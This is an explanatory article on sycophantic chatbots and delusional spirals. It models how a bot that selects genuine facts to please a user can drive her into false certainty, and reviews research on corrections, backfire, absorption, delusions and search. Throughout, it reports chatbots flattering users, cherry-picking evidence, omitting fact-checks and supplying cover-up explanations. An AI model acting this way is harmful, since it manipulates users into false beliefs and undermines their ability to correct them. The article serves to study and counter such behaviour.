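Tracking the user's odds step by step through the model shows how much the tipping point matters. Her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is 0.8% with an impartial bot and about 15% with a fully sycophantic factual bot. Nearly all of the spirals with the sycophantic bot happen within 100 rounds.

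For a hallucinating bot, the tipping point is p > 0.4 + 0.1/π. That is only 50% at π = 1, and a tipping point exists whenever π is above about 0.17. Making the bot factual therefore helps, because the user has to be more convinced of the false belief before the drift turns against her, and the bot has to be more sycophantic for it to turn at all.

Much of this benefit depends on the bot having only two facts to choose from, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. A bot that retrieves five independent facts can find one that supports the user's falsehood in 92% of rounds. With ten facts, the figure is 99.4%, and the tipping point at π = 1 falls almost to 50%, as it would if the bot were free to lie. Retrieving more documents therefore gives a sycophantic bot more material to choose from, even though it would make an impartial bot better informed.

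### How much outside evidence it takes

Suppose an impartial source takes over some of the rounds from the sycophantic bot and reports a randomly chosen fact of the same weight as the others. This has the same effect as lowering π. To remove the tipping point, the impartial source must take over more than 58% of the rounds from a fully sycophantic factual bot, or more than 83% from a hallucinating one, so an occasional neutral search result is far from enough.

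Fewer interventions are enough if each carries more weight. Consider a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood, for whom the bot's pull is strongest. A fully sycophantic factual bot confirms her belief in 64 rounds out of 100 and contradicts it in 36, a surplus of 28 confirming reports. Over ten rounds the average surplus is 2.8, which multiplies her odds by 1.5^2.8, or about 3.1. A fact-check after every ten rounds will therefore outweigh the bot on average if its likelihood ratio in favour of the truth exceeds about 3.1 and the user gives it full weight. The necessary ratio grows exponentially with the gap between checks:

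| Rounds between fact-checks | Ratio needed against a factual sycophant | Ratio needed against a hallucinating sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 58 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 3,300 |
| 50 | 290 | 640 million |

The last column suggests that truthfulness and fact-checking work better together than alone. A bot forced to stick to real facts can still mislead the user, but an ordinary fact-check can then give her the correction she needs.

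These ratios assume that the check always favours the truth. A checker that makes mistakes will sometimes push the user the wrong way. If it is equally accurate on true and false claims, it needs to be right about 84% of the time to counteract a factual sycophant with one intervention every ten rounds, which gives each verdict a likelihood ratio of about 5.3.

The assumption that the user gives corrections full weight matters even more. If a correction moves her only half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale, the necessary ratio is squared, from 3.1 to 9.7. People often discount corrections, as the next section describes, and a chatbot that explains evidence away can encourage them to do so.

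A single correction works best early. At π = 1, it needs to bring the user below 71%, after which the conversation tends to lead her to the truth. This takes a likelihood ratio of 1.7 if she is at 80%, but about 41 if she has already reached 99%. A correction with a ratio of 10 would lower her only from 99% to about 91%, and the bot would then tend to push her back up.

All of these figures also depend on the evidence reaching the user. If software adds the fact-check only to the bot's context, a factual sycophant can leave it out like any other fact. A note on the user's screen avoids this problem because the bot can't control whether she sees it.

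Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach similar conclusions with a different kind of model, in which belief changes continuously. Left alone, the user settles back towards her usual view at a rate that depends on her own tendencies. Sycophancy pushes her away from that view with a strength equal to the bot's echoing multiplied by her liking for flattery. Beyond a critical strength, a small initial leaning grows into a stable conviction, which sufficiently strong and authentic outside information can reverse. However, this reversal follows from the model's assumptions that authentic information pushes towards the truth and that the user doesn't reinterpret it.

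In Ghosh and colleagues' treatment of the factual sycophant, the bot picks sources that match the user's current belief, and her trust in those sources adds to the feedback. A user who trusts citations more is therefore easier to mislead, even if every citation is genuine. To detect such a bot, they suggest starting several separate conversations as a nearly undecided user who leans slightly one way or the other, and checking whether the bot supplies conflicting evidence. Brooks could have run this fresh-context check without understanding the mathematics.

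### Testing the assumptions

The chance of a catastrophic spiral depends heavily on the user's starting belief. With a fully sycophantic factual bot, it is 15% for a naive user who starts out undecided. It drops to roughly 1 in 2,000 if she starts with a 10% belief in the falsehood, and to less than one in a million if she starts at 1%. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates but doesn't change the pattern across conditions. But few people start out undecided about an outlandish claim, such as that they have overturned physics, and with rates this low, selected facts alone can't plausibly explain how a sceptical person comes to believe one. A real spiral may instead advance through many smaller claims, each of which seems about as likely as not at the time. Brooks's spiral began with an ordinary question about pi.

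The right value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate from SycEval, a test in which researchers object to a model's answer and record whether it changes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that SycEval found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but that models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. *PARROT* (2025) notes that most of the changes were towards the right answer. The wording of the objection also affects the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that some of SycEval's objections name an alternative answer and others don't. In its tests on small open models, naming an alternative raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

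None of these figures measures π, the rate at which a chatbot selects evidence to please the user. If π were as low as 14.7%, neither the factual nor the hallucinating bot would have a tipping point. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides a more relevant measurement. Its chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. The factual bot in the model would show the same gap at a π of about 0.58, which puts the tipping point at 86%. The comparison is loose because a real reply usually contains several arguments, while the model's bot reports a single fact.

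The model also allows only two answers, and both the user and the bot know how strongly each fact bears on them. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* lists the binary question and the idealised user as the study's biggest limitations. (Despite that headline, the paper's results come from simulations, not a proof.) Absorption is impossible with only two fixed answers. Marta could blame her lottery rule's failures on sabotage, but the simulated user has no third explanation. The model may therefore make outside evidence look more effective than it is.

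In other respects the model may overestimate the danger. Its bot draws two new, independent facts in every round, so a sycophantic bot never runs out of them. For many false beliefs, only a limited number of true facts seem to support the belief, and a real chatbot would soon have to repeat itself. A careful user would ignore the repetitions, but one who counted them again, or treated ten websites that copied the same story as ten separate pieces of evidence, would spiral faster than the model predicts.

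The naive user is also extremely trusting, treating every reply as an honest report and never wondering about its source. An ordinary person who pays little attention to what a chatbot tells her would be harder to mislead. It is therefore doubtful that the naive user fits Chandra and colleagues' description of their ideal reasoners as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot.

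Real chatbots differ from the simulated one in how they respond to doubt. When the simulated user says something true, the sycophantic bot immediately switches to looking for facts that support it, whereas ChatGPT reassured Brooks when he expressed doubts. A real chatbot's earlier messages also seem to affect what it says next, while the simulated bot's do not. However, the chat logs do support the simulation's feedback loop. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted Mehta and colleagues' data significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user.

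Experiments with people give the model mixed support. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 participants to work out a rule about numbers from examples supplied by a chatbot. Of those who received randomly chosen valid examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 participants, talking to the mildly sycophantic chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with not using a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think its replies contained enough useful information, including counterarguments, to outweigh the flattery.

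## What corrections do to a false belief

In the simulations, a fact-check could stop a spiral because the user gave it full weight. Psychologists and political scientists have spent decades measuring how much weight real people give to corrections. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a false claim, some also read a correction, and the researchers compare the two groups' beliefs. Corrections usually reduce the false belief without eliminating it, and their effect fades over time. Most of these volunteers saw the claim only once or twice and had no chatbot defending it, so the results probably overstate what a correction would achieve in a spiral.

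### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, had people read short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. For some readers, a later message said the closet had held no paint or cylinders. The readers then answered open questions about the fire, such as why it had spread so quickly.

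Many readers still blamed the paint and the gas after the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People keep reasoning from a claim after it has been corrected, even if they remember the correction well. In Johnson and Seifert's experiments, the effect appeared when the false detail explained the fire, but not when the story only mentioned it in passing. Rejecting the paint explanation leaves readers without a cause for the fire, so they return to it when a question asks for one. The effect shrank when the correction came with another plausible cause, such as evidence of arson.

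A user in a spiral also has many things to explain. If a friend tells Marta only that the lottery has no pattern, she still has to explain why the chatbot praised her rule for weeks and why the rule predicted six draws in a row. A better correction would add that the chatbot praises nearly everyone and that streaks of six are common in 200 random draws. Like this correction, Gemini's answer to Allan Brooks explained ChatGPT's apparent successes as well as rejecting them.

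In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), participants who first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect relied less on retracted information, but did not stop relying on it. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts had a smaller effect. Adding an alternative explanation to the detailed warning reduced reliance further but did not eliminate it. The standard notice under a chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes resembles the weaker, general reminder.

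The effect is also not universal. Much of the evidence comes from a small set of invented stories like the warehouse fire, and experiments with other stories have sometimes found no continued influence. Participants in these studies had nothing to lose by giving up the false belief, whereas people in spirals have often staked their reputation or savings on it.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

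Political scientists once feared that a correction could strengthen the belief it targets. Nyhan and Reifler named this the backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, they gave 130 students a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among the other students, the correction lowered that share from 22% to 13%.

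Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people argue silently against unwelcome information and end up with more reasons for their view than they had before. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the doubling reflects the answers of a handful of students. The survey also asked whether Iraq had the weapons "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American troops arrived. A student could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree, so some of the apparent backfire may have come from students who had taken in the correction.

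A second experiment in spring 2006 supports this suspicion but doesn't settle it. Nyhan and Reifler simplified the article and the question, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. The possible reasons they give include the new wording, changes in what Republican politicians were saying, and the war's declining importance to conservatives. Nyhan (2021) counted backfire in two of the five studies he and Reifler had run, the first weapons experiment and one on the belief that tax cuts raise government revenue.

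Much larger experiments then failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 politically divisive issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any issue. Corrections had a significant effect on liberals for 85% of the issues, on moderates for 96% and on conservatives for 83%, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Other researchers have reported backfire in subgroups, but the subgroups differ from study to study, as you would expect if many of the findings were due to chance.

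Fear of backfire is therefore a poor reason to withhold a correction from someone with an ordinary mistaken belief. This is less certain for someone in an escalating AI conversation. Wood and Porter's volunteers had only their own counterarguments, but a chatbot can write a long rebuttal in seconds, and no experiment on backfire has given participants that kind of help.

### How large the effects are, and how long they last

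Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of the size of the effect. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to Unring the Bell*, combined 65 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and rejecting the false claim. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up for the experiment but only 0.14 for false claims already in circulation. If the corrected and uncorrected groups are the same size, these two figures correspond to shifts of about 1.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. A belief formed in an escalating AI conversation falls between the two kinds of claim, since it is as new as a made-up claim but matters to the person who holds it, as a claim already in circulation does.

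In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) compared people who had read a false claim and its correction with people who had read neither. The average difference was tiny, a correlation of 0.05, so in the laboratory a correction undoes most of the false claim's effect. More of the effect remained if the claim came from a credible source, if people had met it several times before the correction, or if the correction came late. A spiral usually has all three features. Brooks had trusted ChatGPT for years, and he read its claims about his theory many times before anyone disputed them.

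Scientific claims may be especially hard to correct. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) pooled 74 reports and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero, although detailed corrections did better than brief ones. That is discouraging for attempts to correct users who think they have overturned physics, but the finding may not apply to them, because the studies mostly concern public controversies, such as vaccines and climate change, in which people have heard the false claim from many sources.

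Estimates of how fast corrections fade also differ. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading one lowered belief in the false claim by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada*, Carey and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks worked at first, but the benefit did not last until later waves of the survey, even for people who had read several.

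False beliefs can persist even when corrections don't backfire, if people keep hearing the false claims. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan blames politicians and media who keep repeating such claims, and he recommends reducing that repetition as well as informing the public. In an escalating AI conversation, the repetition comes from the chatbot, which may repeat the claim dozens of times a day.

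### How a belief survives the evidence against it

All of these studies measure how far beliefs move, but they pay less attention to what people do with the evidence when their beliefs don't change. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) offers an explanation that doesn't assume bad reasoning. A theory makes predictions only in combination with auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions that connect it to observations. When a prediction fails, either the theory or one of these assumptions must be wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

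Blaming an auxiliary assumption instead of the theory is sometimes right. In the 1840s, the orbit of Uranus didn't fit Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it did not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

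Marta is again 80% sure that her lottery pattern is a real discovery. She describes it to a statistician and gets no reply. If the discovery is false, we assume that silence has probability 0.95, because experts rarely answer cranks. If it is true and the lottery operator is pressing experts to keep quiet, silence also has probability 0.95. If it is true and nobody is suppressing it, the probability is only 0.1. The auxiliary hypothesis is that nobody is suppressing the discovery, and how much the silence lowers Marta's confidence depends on how much she trusts that assumption.

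Suppose she thinks that a true discovery would have a 10% chance of being suppressed. The probability of silence if she is right is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185. Dividing by 0.95 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.19, which cuts her odds from 4 to 0.78 and her belief to 44%. If she instead thinks the chance of suppression is 90%, the probability of silence if she is right is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, the ratio is 0.91, and her belief falls only to 78%. She also becomes more suspicious of the operator, because she is now 99% sure, up from 90%, that the discovery is being suppressed if it is true.

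Silence from more experts doesn't solve the problem. The next table shows her belief after several have failed to reply, assuming that the operator would press either all of them or none and that they otherwise act independently.

| Experts who stay silent | Suppression impossible | Suppression 10% likely if true | Suppression 90% likely if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 44% | 78% |
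| 2 | 4% | 31% | 78% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 29% | 78% |

In the two right-hand columns, belief stops falling. Each silence makes "true but not suppressed" less credible, and once that possibility is gone, further silence is equally probable under the two that remain. Gershman gives a formula, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, for evidence that rules out exactly this combination of theory and auxiliary:

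P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

Here P(h) is the belief in the theory before the evidence, P(h|d) is the belief after it, and P(a|h) is the probability of the auxiliary if the theory is true. With P(h) = 0.8 and a 90% chance of no suppression, the formula gives 0.08/0.28, or 29%. With a 10% chance of no suppression, it gives 0.72/0.92, or 78%. The values in the table settle at these levels.

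Silence can even raise belief. Suppose Marta thinks that suppression is 90% likely and that experts politely correct 30% of the cranks who write to them. The probability of silence is then 70% if she is wrong and 86.5% if she is right, so silence raises her belief from 80% to 83%. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one supporting each side, and moved further apart. Gershman discusses a similar explanation for this result, in which a reader who suspects researchers of bias may mainly become more suspicious after reading an unwelcome study.

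A chatbot could raise someone's suspicion as high as 90% by talking about cover-ups for weeks before the first letter goes out. ChatGPT gave Brooks such an explanation only after experts had ignored him, when it should have carried little weight. Gershman's account suggests why it might persuade people anyway. He argues that people expect only a few explanations to matter (sparsity) and expect each of them to predict events with near certainty (determinism). Someone with these expectations who is unsure which explanation applies will shift quickly to whichever one makes the surprising event look inevitable. When a toy works only some of the time, even four-year-olds tend to infer that a hidden cause is blocking it instead of accepting chance.

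Gershman also describes an experiment he and his colleagues ran on how auxiliaries affect learning. Participants chose between two mines in search of gold. In one version, they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents of the mine with rocks. In another, a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. People learned less from finding rocks when they could blame the bandit, as the theory predicts. Marta's lottery operator plays the same role as the bandit, but the participants had reason to suspect interference because the experimenters had told them about it.

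If this account is right, challenging the central belief directly will do little. Gershman recommends weakening the assumptions that protect it. Someone might ask Marta how the operator could know whom she had written to, or why a statistician in another country would obey. If her estimate of suppression drops from 90% to 10%, the silence she has already met counts against her rule again and lowers her belief in it to 44%. Someone could also give her a test whose failure suppression couldn't explain. For example, a friend could withhold the results of past draws and ask Marta to predict them. Suppose she would fail only 5% of the time if her rule worked, but always if it didn't. A failure would then cut her belief from 78% to about 15%, because the operator can't interfere with results that are already in the friend's drawer.

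The example's numbers make silence stronger evidence than it usually is. Busy experts ignore many letters, including good ones. If they ignored half of all true discoveries, one silence would lower Marta's belief only to 70%, even with suppression at 10%. Gershman also doesn't claim that people calculate like this. He grants that wishful thinking could explain many of the same observations, and that nobody has yet measured people's assumptions and likelihoods systematically enough to test the theory. The philosopher Mandelbaum takes the opposing view that belief change serves a "psychological immune system", which protects the person, and only looks rational in some cases. If Gershman is right, discrediting the suppression story should be enough. If Mandelbaum is right, a user whose chatbot has told him that he is a genius also needs a way to give up the belief without humiliation, or he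 will find another excuse to keep it.

### The flood that didn't come

The most famous account of absorption is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message. According to the message, God had called off the flood because her followers had spread so much light.

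According to the book, the committed members believed more firmly than before and began to seek the publicity they had avoided. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike having conflicting beliefs and try to reduce the conflict. A failed prediction conflicts with a belief that someone has given up a job or a reputation for, and winning converts makes the belief easier to keep.

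Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with Festinger's papers, some of which had only recently been unsealed. The group had looked for converts well before the flood date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a physician, had written to magazines and planned a book, and the researchers' notes from 18 December describe "a great deal of proselytizing." The increase that the book reports therefore rests mainly on the group's new willingness to talk to journalists. A simpler explanation for that willingness is that members had little reason to give interviews while they expected to leave the planet, but good reason to once newspapers were mocking them.

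The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they described. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, Riecken pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead replied passionately that he had given up almost everything and couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken then returned to the house and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. One of the paid observers, Liz Williams, had introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. When Martin heard how Williams and a fellow observer had come to the group, she took their stories as independent confirmation. The Debrief's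 *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

The group soon dissolved. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly treats this as the end of the belief. He found no defence of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings that Martin's later followers compiled. He also points to studies of other groups, including a Baha'i sect that lost members and enthusiasm after the apocalypse it predicted didn't happen.

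But a claim that "our spirits were lifted" is a reinterpretation. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in alien messages, and Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that their commitment deepened after the failure. Kelly and Gulyas are talking about different beliefs. Within months at most, the evidence ended belief in a flood on a particular day, but not the worldview that had produced the prediction. A chatbot user could likewise concede one failed test or give up one supposed invention and still believe that the chatbot is a conscious partner with a mission for them.

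The case is now weak evidence that disconfirmation makes people believe more strongly. The events described in the archive are closer to a spiral than those in the original story, because when doubt was greatest, a trusted companion came back and told the group that his doubts were gone.

### When the belief is a delusion

Martin's followers and Wood and Porter's volunteers could, as far as anyone knows, change their minds in the ordinary way. Someone who has heard that a vaccine is dangerous may have been misinformed, and accurate information may correct the belief. A clinical delusion is by definition fixed, and it often rests on personal evidence that others find baffling. Clinicians see many cases in between, and they disagreed about Brooks.

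Psychologists have tried to measure this resistance with stories unrelated to the delusion. In a typical item, participants read that Jenny can't fall asleep. They rate several explanations, including that she is nervous about an exam and that she is excited about Christmas. They then read that she can't wait for morning, and that she wonders how many presents she will find under the tree. Most people steadily lower their rating of the exam explanation. Woodward, Moritz and colleagues (2006), in *The contribution of a cognitive bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) to delusions in schizophrenia*, found that patients with delusions lowered it less. McLean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017) pooled studies of this and related biases in *Association of the Jumping to Conclusions and Evidence Integration Biases With Delusions in Psychosis*, and found that the biases were stronger in people with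 current delusions than in people with the same diagnosis but without them.

Jenny's presents threaten nobody, so wounded pride can't explain the result. The patients seem to give less weight to contrary evidence in general, which would make a fact-check on any subject less effective. The studies don't establish whether this bias comes before the delusion. It might help a delusion form, or the illness might produce both.

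Direct confrontation has a poor record with delusions. Starting in 1959, the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients in a Michigan hospital who each believed that he was Jesus Christ, as he described in *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* (1964). The men met every day for two years, and none gave up his belief. One decided that the other two were dead and that machines inside them did the talking.

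In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, a talking therapy adapted for delusions and hallucinations, the therapist first builds trust and asks how the person came to the belief and how it affects them. The therapist treats the belief as one possible explanation rather than declaring it false, helps the person think of others, and agrees with them on a way to test these. A man who thinks his neighbours are following him might note down how often he sees them and at what times of day. The aim is often to reduce distress, and the person may or may not become less convinced of the belief.

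Cognitive behavioural therapy has modest benefits on average. Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive-behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia*, found that it reduced delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, and by only 0.08 in trials where the assessors did not know who had received it. The Feeling Safe Programme, a more specialised treatment, did better in a trial by Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme) with befriending for the treatment of persistent persecutory delusions*. The programme helps patients enter situations they fear without their usual precautions, so that they gather their own evidence of being safe. Among 130 patients, those in the programme ended about 11 points lower on a 100-point scale of conviction in their delusions than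 those who spent the same time in friendly conversation with a therapist.

The befriended patients are a useful comparison because they also had someone who listened warmly. Chatbots provide plenty of attention, but the trial suggests that attention works better when it comes with new experience that competes with the delusion. This is consistent with the warehouse fire result, where people also let go of an explanation more easily when they had another to replace it. However, the patients had months of sessions with trained therapists, and no chatbot was reinforcing their delusions between appointments.

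### Which findings carry over to a chatbot's user

For a user who is mistaken but not delusional, the research on ordinary corrections is the better guide, especially early on. It favours a prompt, detailed correction that explains why the chatbot's claims seemed convincing, followed by further corrections before the first one's effect fades. If the user has delusions, the same correction is likely to have less effect. Therapists only partly succeed in correcting delusions over months, so a friend or a chatbot shouldn't expect to correct them in one evening.

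A transcript isn't enough to reliably tell these two users apart, but some methods suit both. Asking what else could explain the results and agreeing on a test in advance are good practice in therapy and follow from Gershman's account of healthy reasoning. They also give the user less to argue against than a flat denial does.

Nearly all spirals share the auxiliary hypothesis that the chatbot is a reliable judge. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man it calls David, who offered to look at a friend's programming project. None of the code made sense, and any that ran did nothing. The friend, Michael, believed that he and ChatGPT had found a critical flaw in physics, and he sent David thousands of pages of conversation. They discussed how anyone could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying. This was a good question because all of Michael's other evidence depended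 on the answer, so David didn't need to refute the physics. The discussion didn't change Michael's mind at the time, and David came away feeling that he had been talking to a member of a cult.

A user can test this assumption without any expertise. One way is to give the chatbot an obviously worthless theory in a new chat, with memory switched off, and see whether it praises that too. If it does, its praise for the user's own theory loses most of its value. Any correction the chatbot later passes on also loses most of its value, which is a reason to let the user read the outside source directly.

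## When looking a claim up makes it more believable

A user who no longer trusts a chatbot's summaries can look a claim up themselves, as technology companies, charities and government agencies all recommend for suspicious news. However, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles, so an honest attempt to check a claim can end up strengthening belief in it. Participants used ordinary search engines and had no chatbot encouraging them, so the experiments differ considerably from an escalating AI conversation.

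### Checking false news with a search engine

The researchers ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. They picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and, in most experiments, sent them to participants within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers used their most common verdict to classify each article as either true or false/misleading.

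In the first experiment, researchers randomly chose some of the 3,006 participants and told them to search online before judging the articles. This group rated false articles as true 5.7 percentage points more often than the others did, a relative increase of 19%.

In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. The share who rated a false article as true rose by 7.1 percentage points for new articles, by 6.6 for the same articles at least three months later, and by 6.7 for articles about COVID-19. Among those who had correctly rated a new article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. Some people might change their answers because they are asked twice, but the effect also appeared in the two experiments that compared separate groups.

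In the fifth experiment, 1,677 people agreed to install a browser extension that could record their top ten Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The increase was concentrated among people who got at least a tenth of their results from news sites that NewsGuard, a rating service, considered unreliable. People whose results came only from very reliable sites believed the false articles about as often as people who had not searched. This comparison can't prove that poor results caused the false beliefs, because the people who got them may have differed in other ways.

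The results depended heavily on how the search was worded. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these copied queries returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because the search found the original article again, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. On these figures, however, copied queries account for only about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site.

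One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches containing "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches containing "famine" without "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine has few reliable pages to return. Low-quality publishers use distinctive phrases and copy one another's stories, while reliable outlets have no reason to use those phrases. A reader who searches for such a phrase therefore finds several sites that seem to agree.

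Those extra sites should often have made readers more suspicious. People who searched about a false article found an unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for a true article, so finding one is evidence that the article is false, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. But a reader who doesn't recognise the site as unreliable sees only another report of the same story.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth. The gains were smaller or absent when people had already judged the article once. Someone who checks a mixture of true and false news may therefore benefit overall. A user in a spiral benefits much less, because the story they keep checking is false.

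The results may not hold for every search engine or every kind of claim. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another about what was false, and search results have changed since 2021. A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched the internet. They already found the videos fairly untrustworthy before searching, so they may have looked for reasons to doubt them.

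### Queries that fit what the searcher believes

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants to test the parts of what they call the narrow search effect. In this effect, people word their queries to fit what they already believe, the search engine returns results for those queries, and their beliefs change less than they would after a broader search.

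The researchers asked 768 people for their views on topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned towards one side. The terms tended to match people's existing views, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, in a second group, where people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this group said they had worded the search to confirm their beliefs, and leaving them out barely changed the result. People can therefore bias a search even when they are sincerely trying to find out the truth.

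The researchers then assigned the search terms at random, so that the groups' earlier beliefs would be similar on average. People who searched for "Nuclear energy is good" ended up 1.39 standard deviations more favourable to it than people who searched for "Nuclear energy is bad". The difference was smaller on other topics, down to 0.29 for crime rates. In another test, the beliefs of people who saw identical results under different search terms didn't differ. This suggests that the results, not the wording of the search terms, changed people's opinions.

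ChatGPT-3.5 produced similar effects. Its answers to opposite queries moved people about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though each answer acknowledged the other side. Searching also affected behaviour in a laboratory study, where 52% of Dutch students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

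Narrow queries explain only part of why beliefs survive a search. When people searched for the health effects of caffeine using their own terms, a one-point difference in their beliefs beforehand predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. When everyone used the same balanced term, it still predicted a 0.55-point difference.

### A chatbot that draws its examples from the user's guess

Unlike a search engine, which can return only pages that exist, a chatbot can write new examples to fit whatever the user suggests. Batista and Griffiths studied the consequences using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people see the numbers 2-4-6, learn that they follow a hidden rule, and propose other sets of three numbers to work it out. Most propose sets that fit their first guess. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, hears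 that it fits the hidden rule, and never discovers that the rule is any three increasing numbers.

In the new experiment, the chatbot supplied the examples, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. All 557 participants started with 2-4-6. The researchers assigned them to five versions of GPT-5.1, which differed in their instructions:

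| Version of the chatbot | How it chose the next example | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about examples, but it praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up by two" | 8.4% |
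| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | No special instruction about examples | 5.9% |

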